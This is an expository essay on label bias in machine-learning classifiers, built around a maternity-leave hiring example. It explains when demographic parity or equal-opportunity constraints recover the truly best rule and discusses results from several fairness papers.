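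### A measured loss that is a real gain

Suppose a company has equal numbers of male and female applicants, and half of each sex are suitable. The recruiters judged the men correctly but labelled as unsuitable every woman who had taken maternity leave, including 40% of the suitable women. The records therefore show 50% of the men and 30% of the women as suitable, and 10% of all labels are wrong.

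| Rule | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the records | 50% | 30% | 100% | 90% |
| Select everyone suitable | 50% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Copy the records, then add women at random | 50% | 50% | 90% | 86% |
| Copy the records, then drop men | 30% | 30% | 90% | 80% |

Going from the first rule to the second appears to lower accuracy by 10 points when judged against the records, but actually raises it by 10. The last two rules also satisfy parity and match the second rule's accuracy on the records, yet they are worse than copying the records. This can happen because parity determines only how many women get offers, not which women.

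Separate cut-offs for men and women don't solve this. In the records, a suitable woman who took leave and an unsuitable woman both have a zero chance of a positive label, so no cut-off can separate them. Lipton and colleagues proved that separate cut-offs are at least as accurate as a blind rule when the true probabilities are known, but this company doesn't have those probabilities.

The covariance constraint happens to do better. Suppose the classifier has two features, whether an applicant has the right qualifications and whether she has taken maternity leave. Men and women are equally qualified, so a covariance of zero forces the weight on leave to zero. Of the applicants with the qualifications, 80% have a positive label, so the classifier selects them all and is right every time. But this example favors the constraint, which would also suppress a feature more common among women that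 really did predict poor performance.

### Errors at random

Now suppose the recruiters mislabelled the same 40% of suitable women at random. A suitable woman still has a 60% chance of a positive label, so the most accurate rule on the records selects her, just as it would if the labels were correct. This rule is 90% accurate against the records and 100% accurate against the true labels, and it already selects women and men at equal rates.

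That stops being true once more than half of the suitable women are mislabelled. At 60%, the rule that best matches the records, if it can use sex, rejects every woman. It is 90% accurate against the records but 75% accurate against the truth. The best rule under parity selects everyone with the qualifications, and is 85% accurate against the records and 100% accurate against the truth. Parity therefore lowers measured accuracy by 5 points while raising true accuracy by 25.

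A classifier that can neither see nor infer sex avoids the mistake without any constraint, because 70% of all qualified applicants still have a positive label. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports experiments on medical images that are consistent with this. The models were trained with a random quarter of one group's positive cases mislabelled, then tested on correct labels. They showed no significant loss of accuracy where group membership could be predicted from the images only with an AUC below 0.9. As the groups became easier to tell apart, performance fell further for the mislabelled group.

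The share of wrong labels also affects accuracy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) flips positive labels in the disadvantaged group and reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. For logistic regression on COMPAS, with race as the sensitive feature, balanced accuracy was 67% with no flips, 68% with a fifth of the labels flipped and 58% with four fifths flipped.

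### Simulations with known true labels

Real datasets rarely contain trustworthy labels alongside the biased ones, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) simulated the bias in *Unlocking Fairness*. They used synthetic data and the COMPAS records, and for COMPAS they treated the recorded labels as true and added biased ones. In both cases they first made the true labels independent of group, which for COMPAS meant dropping some records.

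They trained ordinary and parity-seeking classifiers on the biased labels and computed F1 scores against both the biased and the true labels. Against the biased labels, the parity-seeking classifiers sometimes scored lower, as in most of the literature. Against the true labels, they scored higher than the ordinary classifier, and the gap grew with the amount of bias.

This can look circular, since the simulation assumes equal rates across groups and then finds that parity helps. Wick and colleagues raise this objection and answer that a classifier deciding at random is also fair, so fairness alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. That is right, but the result still depends in large part on the assumption of equal rates. When they kept the original difference between the groups in COMPAS, parity lowered the true F1 score when label bias was small and raised it only once the bias was large enough.

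### When a constraint recovers the best rule

Blum and Stangl (2019) use proofs rather than simulations in *Recovering from Biased Data*. In their model, the best possible rule selects the same share of both groups and misclassifies a random share *δ* of each. The training data are biased only for the disadvantaged group, which makes up a share *r* of the population. A random share *ν* of its positive labels are changed to negative, and some of its records may also be missing, at a rate that depends on the true label.

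Their main result concerns equal opportunity, which requires the classifier to accept the same share of suitable people in each group. With unlimited data, the most accurate classifier that meets this constraint on the biased data is the best rule for the true labels, provided two inequalities hold. For label errors alone, they reduce to

$$2r\nu(1-\delta)<1-2\delta$$

If the groups are equally large and the best rule is wrong about 20% of people, the constraint recovers that rule as long as fewer than 75% of the suitable women are mislabelled. Recovery is easier when the disadvantaged group is smaller, because the correctly labelled group then makes up most of the training data.

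The result no longer holds if the constraint also requires equal false positive rates. In the example with 40% random errors, the correct rule makes offers to 29% of the women recorded as unsuitable and to none of the men recorded as unsuitable. Judged by the recorded labels, the rule appears to favour women, so the constraint forbids it.

When label errors are the only bias, demographic parity recovers the best rule exactly when equal opportunity does. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove the exact condition for demographic parity, and in this case it reduces to the same inequality as for equal opportunity. Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity does not recover the best rule, but their counterexample involves missing records. Suppose half of each sex are suitable and half of the suitable women never enter the data.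 The correct rule then selects half of the men in the data and a third of the women, which violates parity. Label errors remove nobody from the data, so this objection does not apply to them.

None of this applies to the recruiters who rejected women for taking maternity leave, because their errors were not random. Equal opportunity fails in that case, because a classifier that copies the records accepts everyone recorded as suitable in both groups. It satisfies the constraint perfectly and still turns away 40% of the suitable women. Demographic parity at least rules that classifier out. Sharma and Deshpande relax other assumptions, for example by letting the best rule's error rate vary from person to person, but they still assume that labels flip at random among suitable people.

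### Missing records and changing populations

When records are missing, the outcome depends on whether the employer equalises selection rates in the incomplete training data or in the original population. Blum and Stangl's counterexample uses the training data, while Sharma and Deshpande's condition uses the original population. An employer can often use the original population, since it usually knows who applied even if it has labels for only some applicants.

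Wick and colleagues tested this idea with a penalty on the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities among unlabelled people. They made positive cases from the protected group rarer in the training data and kept the label bias at 20%. The ordinary classifier disadvantaged the protected group, while two methods that enforced parity on the training records overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. All three lost accuracy. The penalty on unlabelled data kept the ratio of selection rates close to 1 and gave higher accuracy than the ordinary classifier.

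Bias can also build up over several stages. Suppose a screening and two interviews each wrongly mark 40% of the remaining suitable women as unsuitable. After two stages, 64% of the suitable women are mislabelled, and after three, 78%. With equal groups and a best rule that is wrong about 20% of people, neither constraint recovers the best rule once this share passes 75%, as it does at the third stage. Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions for such repeated bias, including missing records.

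Sometimes the labels are correct, but the groups' shares change between training and use. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) study a constraint that gives both groups the same average loss. Suppose an ordinary classifier is wrong about 10% of men and 30% of women, and the best constrained one is wrong about 22% of each. If these rates stay the same in use, the constrained classifier makes fewer mistakes only when women are more than 60% of the new applicants. They also show that under more general changes in the population, the constraint can lower accuracy even where the best rule for the new population satisfies it. Their result concerns equal losses, so it can't be used to determine when equal selection rates would help.

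### When the groups really differ

If every label is right in the records where 50% of the men and 30% of the women are labelled suitable, demographic parity lowers true accuracy by at least 10 points. In the maternity-leave example, parity could raise true accuracy by 10 points with identical records, so no calculation on the records can show which case holds.

If 40% of the women are truly suitable, copying the records and the best rule under parity are both 95% accurate. The parity rule selects all the suitable people plus a sixth of the unsuitable women. Parity always lowers accuracy when the share of suitable women is below 40%, but can improve it when the share is higher, provided the classifier selects the suitable women.

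Poe and El Mestari (2023) argue that the trade-off between accurate outcomes and similar outcomes for groups is an external constraint, not a matter of viewpoint. That holds if the groups' true rates differ. In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) criticize researchers in this area for not examining their assumption that the two conflict. The criticism is fair for papers that treat recorded labels as the truth, but it doesn't show that the conflict is absent from any particular dataset.

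Nor does a well-known theorem on the other side. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, prove that if a classifier satisfies equal opportunity but loses accuracy on the given data, there always exist "ideal" distributions on which it is both fair and optimal. Because such distributions always exist, their existence is no evidence that the data at hand are biased. (Dutta and colleagues also place the bias in the features and take the labels as correct.)

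### Evidence from outside the records

True outcomes for some of the people the recruiters rejected would show whether the records are right. In the maternity-leave example, 20 of every 70 women recorded as unsuitable are actually suitable. If the company gave a trial period to 100 of these women chosen at random, about 29 would do well, while none of 100 rejected men would. If the records were right, nobody in either group would do well. A lender could likewise approve a small random sample of the applications it normally refuses, though some of those loans would go bad.

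The usual correction for training on such a sample weights each person by the inverse of their chance of getting a label, so someone with a 2% chance counts as 50 people. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) warns that small chances make the results very variable.

Without a trial, outcomes for accepted people can stand in for everyone else's only if, among people with the same recorded features, acceptance is unrelated to the outcome they would have. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) states this strong condition formally. The condition probably fails if loan officers also relied on unrecorded impressions from an interview.

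Other evidence concerns the recruiters or the groups' true rates. Blum and Stangl cite a 2004 field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers comparable résumés under different names to test for racial discrimination. Such a study can show that a kind of bias exists, but not how many labels it corrupted at one company. Blum and Stangl also mention crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups while offending rates are similar. For these crimes, an independent estimate of offending shows that arrest records are a poor guide to offending.

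Whether a label is biased also depends on what it is supposed to measure. The income labels in the Adult dataset may accurately record what people earned, but if an employer treats them as a sign of ability, unequal pay for equal work makes them biased.

Even a small set of trustworthy labels is useful for checking a classifier, because biased labels make fairness measures that depend on them misleading, just as they do accuracy. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies models that outline objects in photographs, and corrupts the outlines for one group. On the CelebA photographs, raising the corruption from 50% to 75% shrank the gap in quality between groups from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the corrupted outlines. Measured against the correct outlines, the gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points. In a study of mammograms, *Exploring the interplay of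 label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), setting the cut-off with biased rather than correct labels changed how well the model worked for each group.

To model the errors directly instead of relying on parity, an employer has to know how they arose. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes the assumed path from true to recorded labels as a network of probabilities and trains the classifier to predict the true labels. In the maternity-leave case, the network would need only one link, from leave to a wrongly negative label.
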